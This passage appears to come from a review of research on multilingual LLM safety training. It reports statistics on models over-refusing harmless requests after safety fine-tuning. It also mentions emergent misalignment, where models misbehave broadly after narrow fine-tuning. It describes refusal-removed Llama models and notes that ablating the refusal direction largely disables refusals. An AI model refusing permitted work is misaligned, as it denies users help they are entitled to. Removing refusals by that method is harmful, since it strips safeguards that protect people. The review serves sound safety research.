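*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) tests this more directly, although not across languages. It studied models that behave badly on a wide range of questions after fine-tuning on a narrow set of examples. The more the hidden states of the training and test prompts overlapped, the more similarly fine-tuning shifted them. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuning small models on harmless data in one language can change how often they comply with harmful requests, both in that language and in English, though very unevenly.

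### Shared meaning in the middle layers

English training can transfer in this way only if a model represents the same meaning similarly in different languages. Several studies have found that models partly do this, mostly in their middle layers.

In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) studied Llama 2, whose training data was 89.7% English and 0.13% Chinese. They gave it French words to translate into Chinese, and applied the model's final decoding step to its intermediate hidden states to see which word each layer would favour. For the French "fleur", the middle layers favoured the English "flower", and only the last few switched to the Chinese word. They suggest that the middle layers work in a "concept space" that is closer to English than to other languages, but don't conclude that the model translates everything into English.

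In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested whether whole sentences with the same meaning have similar hidden states. They ran 5,260 English sentences and their professional Chinese translations through four models. At each layer, they calculated the cosine similarity between the final-token hidden states of each sentence and its translation. They then subtracted the average similarity between sentences that were not translations of each other, because a high score might otherwise only mean that the model gives all sentences similar hidden states.

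Wu and colleagues found that models represented translations more similarly than unrelated sentences, most clearly in the middle layers. This was true of two mainly English models (Llama 2 and Llama 3), a mainly Chinese one (Baichuan 2) and BLOOM, which has no dominant language. When Baichuan 2 processed English text, the hidden states in its middle layers were closer to Chinese words, so the shared representation seems to be closest to whichever language dominates pretraining. Altering hidden states using English also changed the models' output for other languages in predictable ways, which shows that the models use the shared representation when they compute an answer.

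Neither study tested a low-resource language. Chinese had a tiny share of Llama 2's training data, but that still came to 2.6 billion tokens.

*Can you map it to English?* (2025) links transfer more closely to shared representation than earlier work did. It compared questions on which transfer from English succeeded with questions on which it failed. In 30 of 33 combinations of language, benchmark and similarity measure, hidden states were closer to their English counterparts when transfer succeeded, though the difference was statistically significant in only eight. Replacing a middle-layer hidden state with the one from the English version of the question also raised the average score of the correct answer. This suggests that some failures arise because the model represents the question differently in the other language.

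The amount of training data affects how similar these representations become. In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) compared models that had each learned only one language. The models' representations matched better with more data, with larger models and between more closely related languages. However, they tested whether the representations of separate models can be aligned, which is a weaker condition than the one in the derivation. The representations of two languages could have the same structure but point in different directions, and the dot products between them might then be close to zero.

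*Why Low-Resource NLP Needs More Than Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) argues that languages benefit less from this kind of transfer if they have little web text or differ greatly in structure from better-resourced languages. According to *Why Better Cross-Lingual Alignment Fails for Better Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026), which studied encoders (models that represent text but don't write it), making representations of different languages more similar often fails to improve performance on actual tasks.

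### Reducing toxic text in 17 languages

The clearest example of English safety training working in other languages is training models not to produce toxic text, such as insults and threats. In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) used DPO to train six models on only English data, which consisted of 24,576 prompts, each with a non-toxic continuation to prefer and a toxic one to avoid.

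They then gave the models prompts designed to elicit toxic text in 17 languages. Each model generated 25 continuations of 20 tokens for each prompt, and an automatic classifier, Perspective API, scored their toxicity from 0 to 1. The toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scored above 0.5. The expected maximum toxicity is the highest score among each prompt's continuations, averaged across prompts.

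| Model | Toxicity probability, before → after | Expected maximum toxicity, before → after | Perplexity, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT (1.3B) | 46.8% → 3.9% | 0.502 → 0.157 | 18.74 → 23.68 |
| BLOOM (1.7B) | 45.6% → 6.3% | 0.493 → 0.185 | 18.56 → 25.38 |
| BLOOM (7.1B) | 49.2% → 14.5% | 0.517 → 0.269 | 19.07 → 21.59 |
| Llama 2 (7B) | 55.5% → 21.4% | 0.557 → 0.314 | 14.31 → 17.01 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 64.2% → 20.1% | 0.613 → 0.298 | 16.27 → 19.93 |
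| Aya-23 (8B) | 56.8% → 23.2% | 0.559 → 0.303 | 15.84 → 18.32 |

Toxicity fell substantially in every model, but less in the larger ones, possibly because they were trained differently. Li and colleagues trained all the weights of mGPT and the smaller BLOOM model. For the others, they used adapters (small sets of extra weights) that made up less than 2% of the trainable weights. When they also trained the smaller BLOOM model with adapters, it remained more toxic than the version with all its weights trained.

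Perplexity rose in all six models after training. It measures how improbable a continuation is according to a separate language model, and higher values usually mean less fluent text. Li and colleagues suggest this is partly because the prompts were toxic, so a polite continuation is less natural than an abusive one. The larger models also wrote less varied text after training. Scores on knowledge and reasoning tests barely changed, but Li and colleagues checked these only for the larger BLOOM model in four languages.

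### Neurons that respond to several languages

Li and colleagues looked for the cause inside mGPT. Each layer of the model has a feed-forward block with 8,192 neurons, and each neuron has a key vector *k* and a value vector *v*. For a hidden state *x*, the block's output is

*a*₁*v*₁ + *a*₂*v*₂ + …, where *a*ⱼ = σ(*k*ⱼ · *x*)

The function σ leaves large positive inputs almost unchanged and maps negative ones to nearly zero. The key vector therefore determines which texts activate the neuron, and the value vector determines which words the neuron then makes more likely.

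To find the neurons behind toxic text, Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier to recognise toxic English comments from the model's hidden states. They selected the 100 value vectors closest to the direction the classifier learned, and kept the 36 whose neurons were active when the model continued toxic English prompts.

Li and colleagues used only English to find these neurons, but many of the value vectors promoted related words in several languages. One raised the probability of words about propaganda, corruption and fraud in English, Russian and other languages. The key vectors also responded to toxic prompts in many languages. When Li and colleagues artificially lowered the activations of all 36 neurons, out of 196,608 in total, average toxicity across the 17 languages fell from 0.175 to 0.032. English DPO training also lowered these neurons' average activation in every language.

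The derivation also applies to the dot product *k* · *x*, because a layer's key vectors are the rows of a weight table like *W*. A training step that weakens a neuron's response to toxic English text also weakens its response to toxic Korean text, in proportion to how much the two texts' hidden states overlap. Li and colleagues similarly argue that transfer depends on how closely a language's representations match those of English, but they studied the neurons only in mGPT, and other models may work differently.

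### Predicting transfer from sentence retrieval

Li and colleagues tested this explanation by measuring how well mGPT matched sentences across languages before the training. They took 200 toxic prompts that existed in every language and recorded the model's representation of each one at every layer. For each prompt in, say, Korean, they found the English prompt with the most similar representation. The retrieval accuracy is the percentage of prompts for which this was the correct translation, averaged over the layers. Random guessing would be correct 0.5% of the time.

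This test measures relative similarity, as Wu and colleagues did by subtracting a baseline. A Korean prompt has to be closer to its own translation than to the 199 other English prompts. A model that represented all toxic prompts almost identically would have high cosine similarity between languages but low retrieval accuracy.

Languages with higher retrieval accuracy had larger percentage reductions in expected maximum toxicity. The correlation, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship, was 0.73 in mGPT, 0.59 and 0.66 in the two BLOOM models, and 0.78 in Llama 2. In mGPT, retrieval accuracy leaves almost half of the variation between languages unexplained.

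Toxicity fell least in Hindi, Korean and Czech, which, along with Arabic, had the least pretraining text in mGPT of all 17 languages. Romance and Germanic languages such as Spanish and Dutch had the highest retrieval accuracy and the largest reductions, but they also share an alphabet and many words with English. This makes the effect of pretraining coverage hard to separate from that of similarity to English. The Czech result hints that coverage matters in its own right, since Czech, like English, is an Indo-European language written in the Latin alphabet.

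Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2024), in *Cross-Lingual Transfer of Debiasing and Detoxification in Multilingual LLMs*, repeated the training on newer models and confirmed that English DPO reduces toxicity in other languages. Expected maximum toxicity in those languages fell from 0.541 to 0.318 in Aya 23 and from 0.539 to 0.341 in Llama 3.1, but only slightly in Gemma 2 9B. However, similarity between sentence representations predicted the reductions only in the Gemma models. A language's share of Common Crawl predicted them more consistently, correlating moderately with the reductions in every model except the Aya ones.

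Neplenbroek and colleagues measured average cosine similarity rather than retrieval accuracy, so their finding doesn't refute the retrieval result. But it makes it less certain that a simple measure of shared representation can predict transfer in any given model.

After English DPO training, Llama 3.1 also replied in the wrong language more often, which a toxicity score alone would not show. In one case, its reply to a German prompt became non-toxic but was no longer in German. Language switching can't explain the whole drop in toxicity, because the toxicity scores included only replies in the prompt's language, and both Aya models became less toxic without switching languages more often.

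Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred continuations alone raised Aya 23's toxicity score from 0.541 to 0.576, while DPO with the same continuations and their toxic counterparts lowered it to 0.318. The model seems to have needed training against toxic text as well as on good examples.

### Why toxic text may be easier than refusal

These results look much better than those for refusal. Li and colleagues contrast them with earlier studies of harmful requests, including one by Shen and colleagues that found limited transfer from English even to Chinese.

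One possible reason is that a model has less need to distinguish between prompts when avoiding toxic text than when refusing harmful requests. Making it less likely to write insults after every prompt does little harm, since most good answers contain none, but making it more likely to refuse every prompt soon makes it useless. This is an inference from the derivation, and none of these studies tested it. In the illustration, the first English example raised scores in the faint-harm language by 4.5 points for harmful requests and 4 points for harmless ones. Such an increase across all requests would be a failure for refusal, but a good result if the score measured how strongly the model avoids insults.

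If this is right, sentence retrieval should predict reductions in toxicity better than it predicts selective refusal. All 200 prompts in the retrieval test were toxic, so a model could match many of them by topic alone, without representing the difference between toxic and harmless prompts. Selective refusal depends on representing that difference.

The two tasks also require different outputs. To avoid toxic text, a model only has to make certain words less likely, and almost any other continuation will do. Refusing requires a particular kind of answer, perhaps in a language for which the model's training data contained no examples of refusals.

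Some of the contrast may come from how researchers measured the two behaviours. Nonsense usually counts as non-toxic, but most refusal studies would not count it as a refusal. A model that writes poorly in a language could therefore appear to have learned to avoid toxic text but not to refuse harmful requests.

The choice of languages also affects the comparison. Li and colleagues included only high- and medium-resource languages because Perspective API doesn't support others. Refusal rates, however, fall most sharply in low-resource languages. A fair comparison would train the same model on both tasks in English and then test both in languages such as Yoruba and Khmer. It would also need a toxicity classifier that works in those languages, or native speakers to judge the answers.

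## Whether the missing ingredient is pretraining data or safety data

English safety training carries over poorly to low-resource languages such as Hausa, and there are two common explanations. One is a lack of safety data, meaning that the model learned enough Hausa in pretraining but was never trained on refusals in Hausa. The other is a lack of pretraining data, meaning that the model doesn't know Hausa well enough to learn from such refusals.

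Translated safety data could help distinguish the two explanations. If the model lacks only examples of refusals in the language, translating the English examples should close most of the gap. If it lacks pretraining data, translated examples should work in Spanish but do little in Hausa, where the model would first need more ordinary text. Lemofouet and colleagues list both shortages among the causes of the gap, which leaves open how much each contributes.

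### Training Llama 2 on translated examples

Shen and colleagues ran this test on the version of Llama 2 7B that Meta had pretrained but not safety-trained. Their data came from HH-RLHF, an English dataset that pairs a better and a worse answer to each request. They translated it into nine other languages with the NLLB-1.3B model, giving them five high-resource languages (English, Chinese, Spanish, Portuguese and French) and five low-resource ones (Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Halh Mongolian and Urdu).

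They first fine-tuned the model on good answers in all ten languages. For reinforcement learning, they then trained a reward model *R* on the translated pairs by minimising

−log σ(*R*(better answer) − *R*(worse answer))

where σ maps any number to between 0 and 1. This loss falls as *R* scores the better answer further above the worse one. Finally, they adjusted the fine-tuned model towards answers that *R* scored highly, with a penalty for moving too far from where it started.

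The table gives average harmful rates, which are harmful answers as a share of harmful answers and refusals combined. It includes Meta's own chat version of the model for comparison.

| Model | High-resource | Change | Low-resource | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 77.4% | | 80.4% | |
| Fine-tuned on translations | 57.4% | −20.0 | 70.6% | −9.8 |
| Fine-tuned, then reinforcement learning | 66.0% | −11.4 | 78.0% | −2.4 |
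| Meta's chat version | 35.6% | −41.8 | 57.0% | −23.4 |

The changes given here are differences between the rates. The paper reports high-resource reductions of 23.0, 14.4 and 44.8 points, each three points too large, apparently because they were calculated from the low-resource figure of 80.4 instead of the high-resource one. Even with the correct figures, fine-tuning on translations helped only about half as much in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones.

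Reinforcement learning undid much of the improvement from fine-tuning, probably because of the reward model. The reward model picked the better of two answers 63.3% of the time in high-resource languages but 49.4% of the time in low-resource ones, no better than guessing, even though it had been trained on translated pairs in those languages.

Individual languages varied widely around the averages. After fine-tuning, the harmful rate fell by 20 points in Hausa, as much as the high-resource average, and by 12 in Igbo. It fell by only 8 points in French and 1 in Kamba.

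These rates also leave out irrelevant answers, which made up most of the model's output. In low-resource languages, the pretrained model gave about 20 harmful answers, 5 refusals and 75 irrelevant answers per 100 requests. After fine-tuning, it gave 8 refusals and still about 20 harmful answers, so the harmful rate fell only because refusals increased. In high-resource languages, refusals rose from about 8 to 16 and harmful answers fell from 25 to 22.

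### Training on one language at a time

Shen and colleagues also trained the model on a single language, which separates the effect of English examples from that of translated ones. Fine-tuning on English alone cut the harmful rate in English from 86% to 43%. In the other four high-resource languages (Spanish, Chinese, French and Portuguese), the rate fell from about 75% to 71% on average, whereas training on all ten languages lowered it to 59%. The safety-data explanation therefore fits these four languages fairly well, because translated examples lowered the harmful rate much more than English ones did.

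Kamba, a Kenyan language, gave the opposite result. The model did not learn to refuse in Kamba even after training on many Kamba refusals. Its harmful rate in the language was 74% before fine-tuning, 75% after fine-tuning on Kamba examples alone, and 78% after adding reinforcement learning.

This is the best evidence in the study for the pretraining explanation, but bad translation could have produced the same result. NLLB-1.3B translated the training examples, the test requests and the model's answers, and its Kamba may have been poor at each stage. A model trained on garbled requests and refusals would learn little about refusing, even if its pretraining data had included plenty of Kamba.

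Translation quality can matter a lot. According to Lemofouet and colleagues, Paul et al. (2025) used a much larger model, Llama 3.1 405B, to translate preference data into Hindi, then filtered out the poor translations. The remaining 40,000 examples worked at least as well as 200,000 unfiltered ones.

### The case for a pretraining cause

Shen and colleagues found that before safety training, the rates of harmful responses in high- and low-resource languages differed by only 3.0 points. After fine-tuning on translated safety data, the rates differed by 13.2 points. Because this data was balanced across languages, they conclude that a shortage of safety examples cannot explain the gap and that too little pretraining text probably can.

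The small initial gap only weakly supports this, since a model without safety training rarely refuses in any language, so both explanations predict that the gap will appear only once developers teach the model to refuse. The safety data was also balanced in quantity but probably not in quality.

Shen and colleagues also ran a more direct test with ALMA, a version of Llama 2 that their co-author Haoran Xu and others had trained further on multilingual text. They fine-tuned ALMA on the same translated safety data and compared it with the original Llama 2. After fine-tuning, ALMA's harmful rate was 68.2% in low-resource languages, compared with 70.6% for Llama 2, and 55.0% in high-resource languages, compared with 57.4%. Both rates were 2.4 points lower, so the gap between low- and high-resource languages did not narrow.

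That result is weak evidence about the effect of low-resource pretraining in particular. Shen and colleagues say ALMA's extra text included low-resource languages because it drew on Flores-200, but Flores-200 is a translation benchmark with only a few thousand sentences per language. They don't report how much text ALMA was trained on in the five languages they tested.

Meta's chat version lowered the rate of harmful responses in low-resource languages by 23.4 points, more than twice as much as fine-tuning on translations into those languages. Meta did not disclose which languages its safety data covered. If the data was mostly English, as seems likely, then more and better safety training in English reduced harmful responses in Hausa and Igbo more than a modest amount of machine-translated data did.

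The experiment therefore shows that this amount of machine-translated data was not enough for one small model from 2023. Training all the weights instead of a small adapter made almost no difference, so using an adapter was not the obstacle. But a single model with fixed pretraining can't show whether better translations would have worked, or how much Kamba text the model would have needed.

### How thin coverage could block safety training

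There are at least three ways that too little pretraining text could prevent a model from learning to refuse. Shen and colleagues did not measure any of them separately.

A tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, has a fixed vocabulary, usually built from the most frequent strings in a sample of training text. Common English words are frequent enough to become single tokens, but a common word in a low-resource language may not be, so the tokenizer splits it into several pieces, sometimes single letters or bytes. The model then starts with one vector for the English word, but only has vectors for the other word's fragments, which also occur in many unrelated words. It has to combine these into the word's meaning in its early layers, and it learns to do so only if the fragments appear together often enough in its training data.

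A model learns what a word means from the text around it. It might see the English word for a weapon in news reports, court records, novels and instructions, all of which link it to injury and crime. If it has seen the Kamba word only a handful of times, perhaps only in Bible translations, it has little basis for such a link. Training on a translated safety example then teaches the model that a certain string of tokens precedes a refusal, without connecting the string to harm. The model may learn nothing general from this, or it may learn to refuse every request in that language, harmful or not, because the language itself is the clearest feature that the harmful examples share.

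The reward model's performance in low-resource languages is consistent with it processing the answers poorly, but bad translations would have the same effect.

**Competition for capacity.** A model has a limited number of weights, and pretraining adjusts them to reduce the average loss over all its text. Suppose that English supplies 50% of the tokens and another language 0.1%. A change to the weights that lowers the other language's loss by 1 but raises the English loss by 0.003 would increase the average loss by

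0.5 × 0.003 − 0.001 × 1 = 0.0005

so training would work against it, even though the benefit to the other language is over 300 times the cost to English. A larger model has more room to represent both languages and faces fewer of these conflicts.

If capacity matters, larger models from the same family should have smaller gaps, but the evidence is mixed. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B gave unsafe answers to 15.9% of translated harmful requests, and the newer Llama 3.3 70B to 5.3%. But the 70B version of the multilingual model Apertus did slightly worse (13.0%) than the 8B version (10.1%). Models of different sizes also differ in their safety training, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of capacity.

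### Restoring refusals in twelve European languages

Several newer studies have had much more success with safety data in other languages. In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) built RefusEU, a dataset of harmful requests in 12 European languages, each paired with a preferred refusal and a harmful answer to avoid. They generated the requests separately in each language rather than translating finished English requests.

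The study started from versions of Llama with 8 and 70 billion weights that others had altered to stop refusing, and trained them with DPO on different mixtures of languages, using 2,889 examples per language. It then measured how often each model gave a harmful answer to 1,400 new harmful requests in each language. The paper calls Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian low-resource. The table lists them as "less-resourced" because some, such as Polish, make up more than 1% of Common Crawl.

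| Training data | 8B, high-resource | 8B, less-resourced | 70B, high-resource | 70B, less-resourced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (altered model) | 59.8% | 59.0% | 67.2% | 68.7% |
| English only | 1.8% | 3.3% | 1.2% | 9.1% |
| Six high-resource languages | 2.6% | 3.9% | 0.6% | 5.2% |
| All 12 languages | 1.1% | 6.0% | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| All except English | 1.4% | 2.9% | 1.2% | 2.9% |
| Meta's released version | 2.0% | 18.5% | 1.6% | 4.4% |

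Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that training on English alone is not enough, and their 70B results support this. English-only training left harmful answers at 19.8% in Slovenian and 13.5% in Slovak, while training on all 12 languages reduced them to 1.5% and 0.7%. But the 12-language mixture also contained 12 times as many examples, so some of its advantage may come from quantity.

For the 8B model, by contrast, English-only training did better in the less-resourced languages than training on all 12, although the paper's text says the balanced mixture was best for both models. However, English-only training also made the 8B model much less likely to reply in the language of the request, with drops of nearly 40% in German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian, so some of its safe answers may have been in the wrong language.

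Krasnodębska and colleagues also trained the 8B model on one language at a time. Training on Latvian alone cut harmful answers in Latvian from 53.9% to 8.1%, whereas training on Kamba had no such effect on Llama 2. Training on English alone cut harmful answers in Latvian even further, to 6.2%. It also worked better than training in the test language for seven of the other 11 languages, including Polish and Lithuanian.

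So this model knew Latvian well enough for safety examples in either language to work. Meta had also safety-trained it before others removed its refusals, and some of that training may have survived. If so, the experiment measured how easily training can restore refusals, and restoring them is probably easier than teaching them for the first time.

The training did little damage to general knowledge. On Global MMLU, the 8B model's average in the less-resourced languages fell from 46.5% to 46.2% after training on all 12 languages, and the 70B model's fell from 68.5% to 68.2%. Writing quality suffered more. A judge model rated the 8B model's answers to everyday requests as less fluent and less correct after training, especially in less-resourced languages. The main results do not report how often the models refuse harmless requests. This is a serious omission, because every RefusEU example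 ends in a refusal, so the model gets no examples of when to help.

### Copying the strength of the English preference

The choice of training method can also decide whether translated data works. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, measured how strongly a model prefers a safe answer to an unsafe one in each language. They define this reward gap as

gap = log *p*(safe answer) ÷ *n*ₛ − log *p*(unsafe answer) ÷ *n*ᵤ

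where *p* is the probability that the model gives to the answer after the request, and *n*ₛ and *n*ᵤ are the numbers of tokens in the two answers. In Llama 3.1 8B, the gap was 1.58 in English, 0.36 in Chinese, 0.05 in Swahili and 0.04 in Bengali. On the same 100 requests, the model's compliance rates were 9%, 22%, 57% and 55%.

Fragmented words may account for some of the difference in reward gaps. If the tokenizer splits Bengali answers into three times as many tokens as English ones, and the total preference for the safe answer is the same, the gap per token is a third as large. But the English gap in Llama is about 40 times the Bengali one, far more than fragmentation alone could explain.

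Their method, multilingual reward gap optimisation (MPO), trains the model to match the English gap in every other language. For each translated example, it minimises

(β × gap in the other language − gap in English)²

where β is a fixed scaling factor and the English gap comes from a frozen copy of the model. A second term keeps the model's English hidden states close to their original values. DPO learns directly from the translated pairs, which may be noisy. MPO also uses them, but the English gap tells it how strong each preference should become.

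Zhao and colleagues translated 100 English preference pairs into six languages with Google Translate and trained models on the resulting 700 pairs. The table gives Llama 3.1 8B's compliance rates on MultiJail.

| Training | English | Chinese | Bengali | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 14.6% | 20.3% | 49.5% | 37.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 12.7% | 9.8% | 31.8% | 39.4% |
| DPO | 6.4% | 3.2% | 22.9% | 37.1% |
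| MPO | 2.2% | 1.0% | 12.4% | 10.8% |

Fine-tuning and DPO repeat the pattern that Shen and colleagues found, with large gains in Chinese and none in Swahili. But MPO used the same translations and cut the Swahili rate by more than two-thirds, which suggests that Llama 3.1 knows enough Swahili to learn from them. On a second set of harmful requests, AdvBench-X, even ordinary fine-tuning lowered the Swahili rate from 48.6% to 17.3%. The failure of one kind of training on translated data therefore does not prove that the model lacks the necessary pretraining.

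General ability outside English changed little. Llama's average on a multilingual knowledge test fell from 45.4% to 44.7%, while its average on multilingual mathematics problems rose from 40.1% to 44.7%. These tests didn't measure whether the model refused more harmless requests.

Neuwinger and colleagues later found no such benefit from MPO. When they ran the public MPO version of Llama 3.1 8B on MultiJail, it gave unsafe answers to 5.1% of requests in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, compared with 4.3% for Meta's version. But Zhao and colleagues count every answer that isn't a meaningful refusal as a failure, including irrelevant ones, while Neuwinger and colleagues count only answers with harmful content. MPO may therefore have mainly replaced irrelevant or evasive answers with refusals, which would lower the compliance rate without reducing harmful answers.

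### Harmful and harmless examples in 44 languages

Neuwinger and colleagues tested safety data on a much larger scale. To build their dataset, MSafeTemp, they took harmful requests in English and replaced the words that made them harmful with labelled blanks. A language model then translated these templates and filled the blanks with either harmful or harmless terms. A smaller part of the data uses local people, groups and events. The dataset contains a large set of harmful requests, many with harmless counterparts in almost the same wording.

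The training data covers 44 languages and the test covers 60, so 16 languages appear only in the test. The researchers first fine-tuned each model on a mixture of about three-quarters general instructions, with the rest made up of refusals and helpful answers to harmless requests. They then applied DPO to pairs of the model's own answers. Apertus seldom complied with harmful requests after fine-tuning, so 53,184 of its 58,272 pairs trained it to answer harmless ones.

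The table shows each model before training, after fine-tuning, and after DPO. The figures for unsafe answers and harmless refusal are averages across the test languages. MMLU (general knowledge) and GSM8K (school mathematics) are English tests of general ability.

| Model | Unsafe answers | Harmless refusal | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.3% → 3.0% → 1.4% | 10.3% → 13.4% → 6.3% | 61.6 → 60.1 → 61.7 | 63.3 → 50.3 → 51.4 |
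| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9% → 1.7% → 2.0% | 4.5% → 14.1% → 5.3% | 72.0 → 65.2 → 63.6 | 84.0 → 67.9 → 68.5 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 21.5% → 4.3% → 2.9% | 2.7% → 28.4% → 19.8% | 67.1 → 60.6 → 62.3 | 83.0 → 75.6 → 76.2 |

Unsafe answers became rare in all three models. Fine-tuning made every model refuse more harmless requests. DPO reversed most of that increase in Llama and left Apertus refusing fewer than before fine-tuning, but Olmo, a mainly English model, still refused about one in five. General ability fell most in mathematics, where Llama lost more than 15 points. MMLU and GSM8K are in English, so they don't measure how the models' abilities in Swahili or Amharic changed.

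The figures for refusals of harmless requests may be too high. In a small study, fluent speakers agreed only 65% of the time that the supposedly harmless requests were harmless. The researchers also rechecked a sample of answers from Apertus and Llama and found that most of the extra refusals after fine-tuning were partial or hedged.

The figures for unsafe answers depend heavily on the judge model. Other judges agreed with it only moderately, and less in low-resource languages than in English. They did confirm that unsafe answers fell substantially.

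### Languages with and without safety examples

Results for individual languages come closer to distinguishing between the two explanations. The table gives the share of unsafe answers in five African languages before training and after both stages.

| Language | In the safety data? | Apertus 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Olmo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | Yes | 13.9% → 1.4% | 16.8% → 2.6% | 20.3% → 1.0% |
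| Amharic | Yes | 31.8% → 1.3% | 15.3% → 3.6% | 5.8% → 23.1% |
| Yoruba | Yes | 26.7% → 1.2% | 20.4% → 2.4% | 15.7% → 2.6% |
| Hausa | No | 11.1% → 6.9% | 8.7% → 3.6% | 19.4% → 6.0% |
| Zulu | No | 12.4% → 9.7% | 26.9% → 6.4% | 16.7% → 3.2% |

In the Apertus results, the missing ingredient appears to be safety data. Unsafe answers almost disappeared in the three languages with safety examples, including Amharic and Yoruba, where they had been most common, but remained fairly common in Hausa and Zulu, which had no safety examples.

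Neuwinger and colleagues are more optimistic about languages without safety examples. Across all 16 of these languages, unsafe answers from Apertus fell from 11.0% to 2.3%, close to the 1.1% in the languages it had trained on. But many of the 16 have close relatives in the training data. Bosnian is very similar to Croatian and Serbian, Galician to Portuguese, and Urdu to Hindi. Without Hausa and Zulu, the average is 1.4%, so these two languages account for about three-quarters of the gap between 2.3% and 1.1%.

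Olmo's results in Amharic fit the pretraining explanation better. Its share of unsafe answers rose from 5.8% to 23.1% after fine-tuning, even though the data included Amharic refusals. Llama improved after training on a sample of the same data, so the Amharic examples can't have been useless. Olmo's initial rate may have been low because its Amharic was too poor to be harmful. Fine-tuning could then have improved its Amharic without teaching it which requests to refuse, though Neuwinger and colleagues didn't test this.

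Olmo's unsafe answers in Swahili fell to 1.0%, but its refusals of harmless Swahili requests rose from 0.3% to 45.1%. In English, they stayed at about 10%. Apertus and Llama became just as safe in Swahili, or nearly so, while refusing 10.5% and 5.6% of harmless requests. Olmo may have partly learned to associate refusal with Swahili instead of with harm, which would explain its higher refusal rate. But it also refused 36.2% of harmless requests in Korean, which has far more web text, so the problem isn't confined to low-resource languages.

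### Whether the newer results refute the pretraining explanation

These results refute the strongest version of the pretraining explanation, that translated safety data can do almost nothing in low-resource languages. Apertus and Llama became much safer in Swahili, Amharic and Yoruba. Li, Yong and Bach also found that safety training in English alone reduced toxic text in 17 languages.

This success did not depend on earlier safety training either. Neuwinger and colleagues also fine-tuned the version of Apertus that had only been pretrained, using safety examples alone. It then gave unsafe answers to 3.0% of harmful requests, the same share as the version that had already been trained to refuse before fine-tuning.

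But the newer studies used stronger base models than Llama 2 and mostly better-resourced languages than Kamba. Neuwinger and colleagues tested only two of the five low-resource languages that Shen and colleagues studied, Hausa and Urdu, and trained on neither. RefusEU contains no African or Asian languages. So a model may need some minimum amount of pretraining text in a language before safety examples work, and Kamba may fall below that minimum in most models.

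Pretraining may also limit the quality of a refusal. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) introduced a set of Hausa safety preferences and tested fine-tuning and DPO. It concludes that training transfers the boundary between safe and unsafe requests more easily than the command of Hausa needed to apply it well. A model that refuses because it can't understand a request gives much weaker protection than one that recognises the harm and explains its refusal in clear Hausa, but most refusal tests would score the two the same.

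The most plausible explanation is that both shortages matter. A model first needs enough pretraining text in a language to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Once it has enough, the main limit is a lack of safety examples, and translated data can help a great deal. Apertus seems to have enough text in Yoruba and Amharic, but Olmo does not seem to have enough in Amharic.

A better test would keep the safety data fixed and vary only the amount of pretraining text. Researchers could continue pretraining one model on increasing amounts of Kamba text, give every version the same carefully checked safety examples, and measure how often each version refuses harmful and harmless requests. The ALMA comparison came closest, but the amount of text in the languages it tested was unknown. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026), which trains only selected internal parts of a model, reports that adding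 text in less-resourced languages makes transfer from high-resource languages more stable, while refusal of harmless requests stays low.

Adding such text after safety training can also make a model less safe. According to Lemofouet and colleagues, Upadhayay and Behzadan (2025) found that fine-tuning a safety-trained model on a new language can weaken its refusals even when all the new data is harmless. A developer who adds Kamba to an existing model would therefore need to repeat at least some of the safety training.

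## Whether languages share one internal signal for refusal

One possible reason English safety training carries over to other languages is that the model has a single internal signal for refusal, which a harmful request can trigger in any language. Researchers look for such a signal in the model's hidden states, then change those states while the model runs to test whether the signal causes refusals.

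### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless English instructions, recorded the hidden states, and calculated

*r* = μ(harmful) − μ(harmless)

where μ is the average hidden state of each group. This difference is the refusal direction. It also has a length, which is the distance between the two averages.

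The averaging matters because any two requests differ in many ways. If a harmful request is about malware and a harmless one is about cooking, the difference between their hidden states mostly reflects the topic. Over many requests, such differences largely cancel, leaving whatever consistently separates the two groups. That should include harm, but it may also include writing style, since the harmful instructions came from safety benchmarks and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset.

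A model can also represent a difference that has no effect on whether it refuses, so finding a refusal direction does not by itself show that the direction affects refusal.

### Testing whether the direction causes refusal

To test this, researchers add the direction to the hidden states of a request:

*h*′ = *h* + α*r*

Here α sets the strength of the change. If α is 1, the average harmless state moves to the average harmful one, because μ(harmless) + *r* = μ(harmful). The text of the request stays the same, so if the model refuses a harmless request that it would normally answer, its later layers must be using something in *r*.

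Arditi and colleagues added the direction while models responded to 100 harmless instructions, and the models began to refuse them. Google's Gemma 7B declined to list three physical benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous. That reason would suit a harmful request, so the direction may represent harm or danger, which then leads to refusal. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and use "refusal direction" only to describe what the vector does.

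Adding the direction to the hidden states is enough to cause refusals. The reverse test removes the direction to check whether the models can refuse without it. After removal, the models refused far fewer harmful requests, and most of their other abilities barely changed.

### Fourteen languages

Wang and colleagues extended both tests to 14 languages. They translated the English instructions into 13 other languages with Google Translate, including German, Japanese, Arabic, Thai and Yoruba, and calculated a refusal direction for each language. They measured compliance on 572 harmful requests per language. A classifier called WildGuard judged the answers, after translation into English where necessary.

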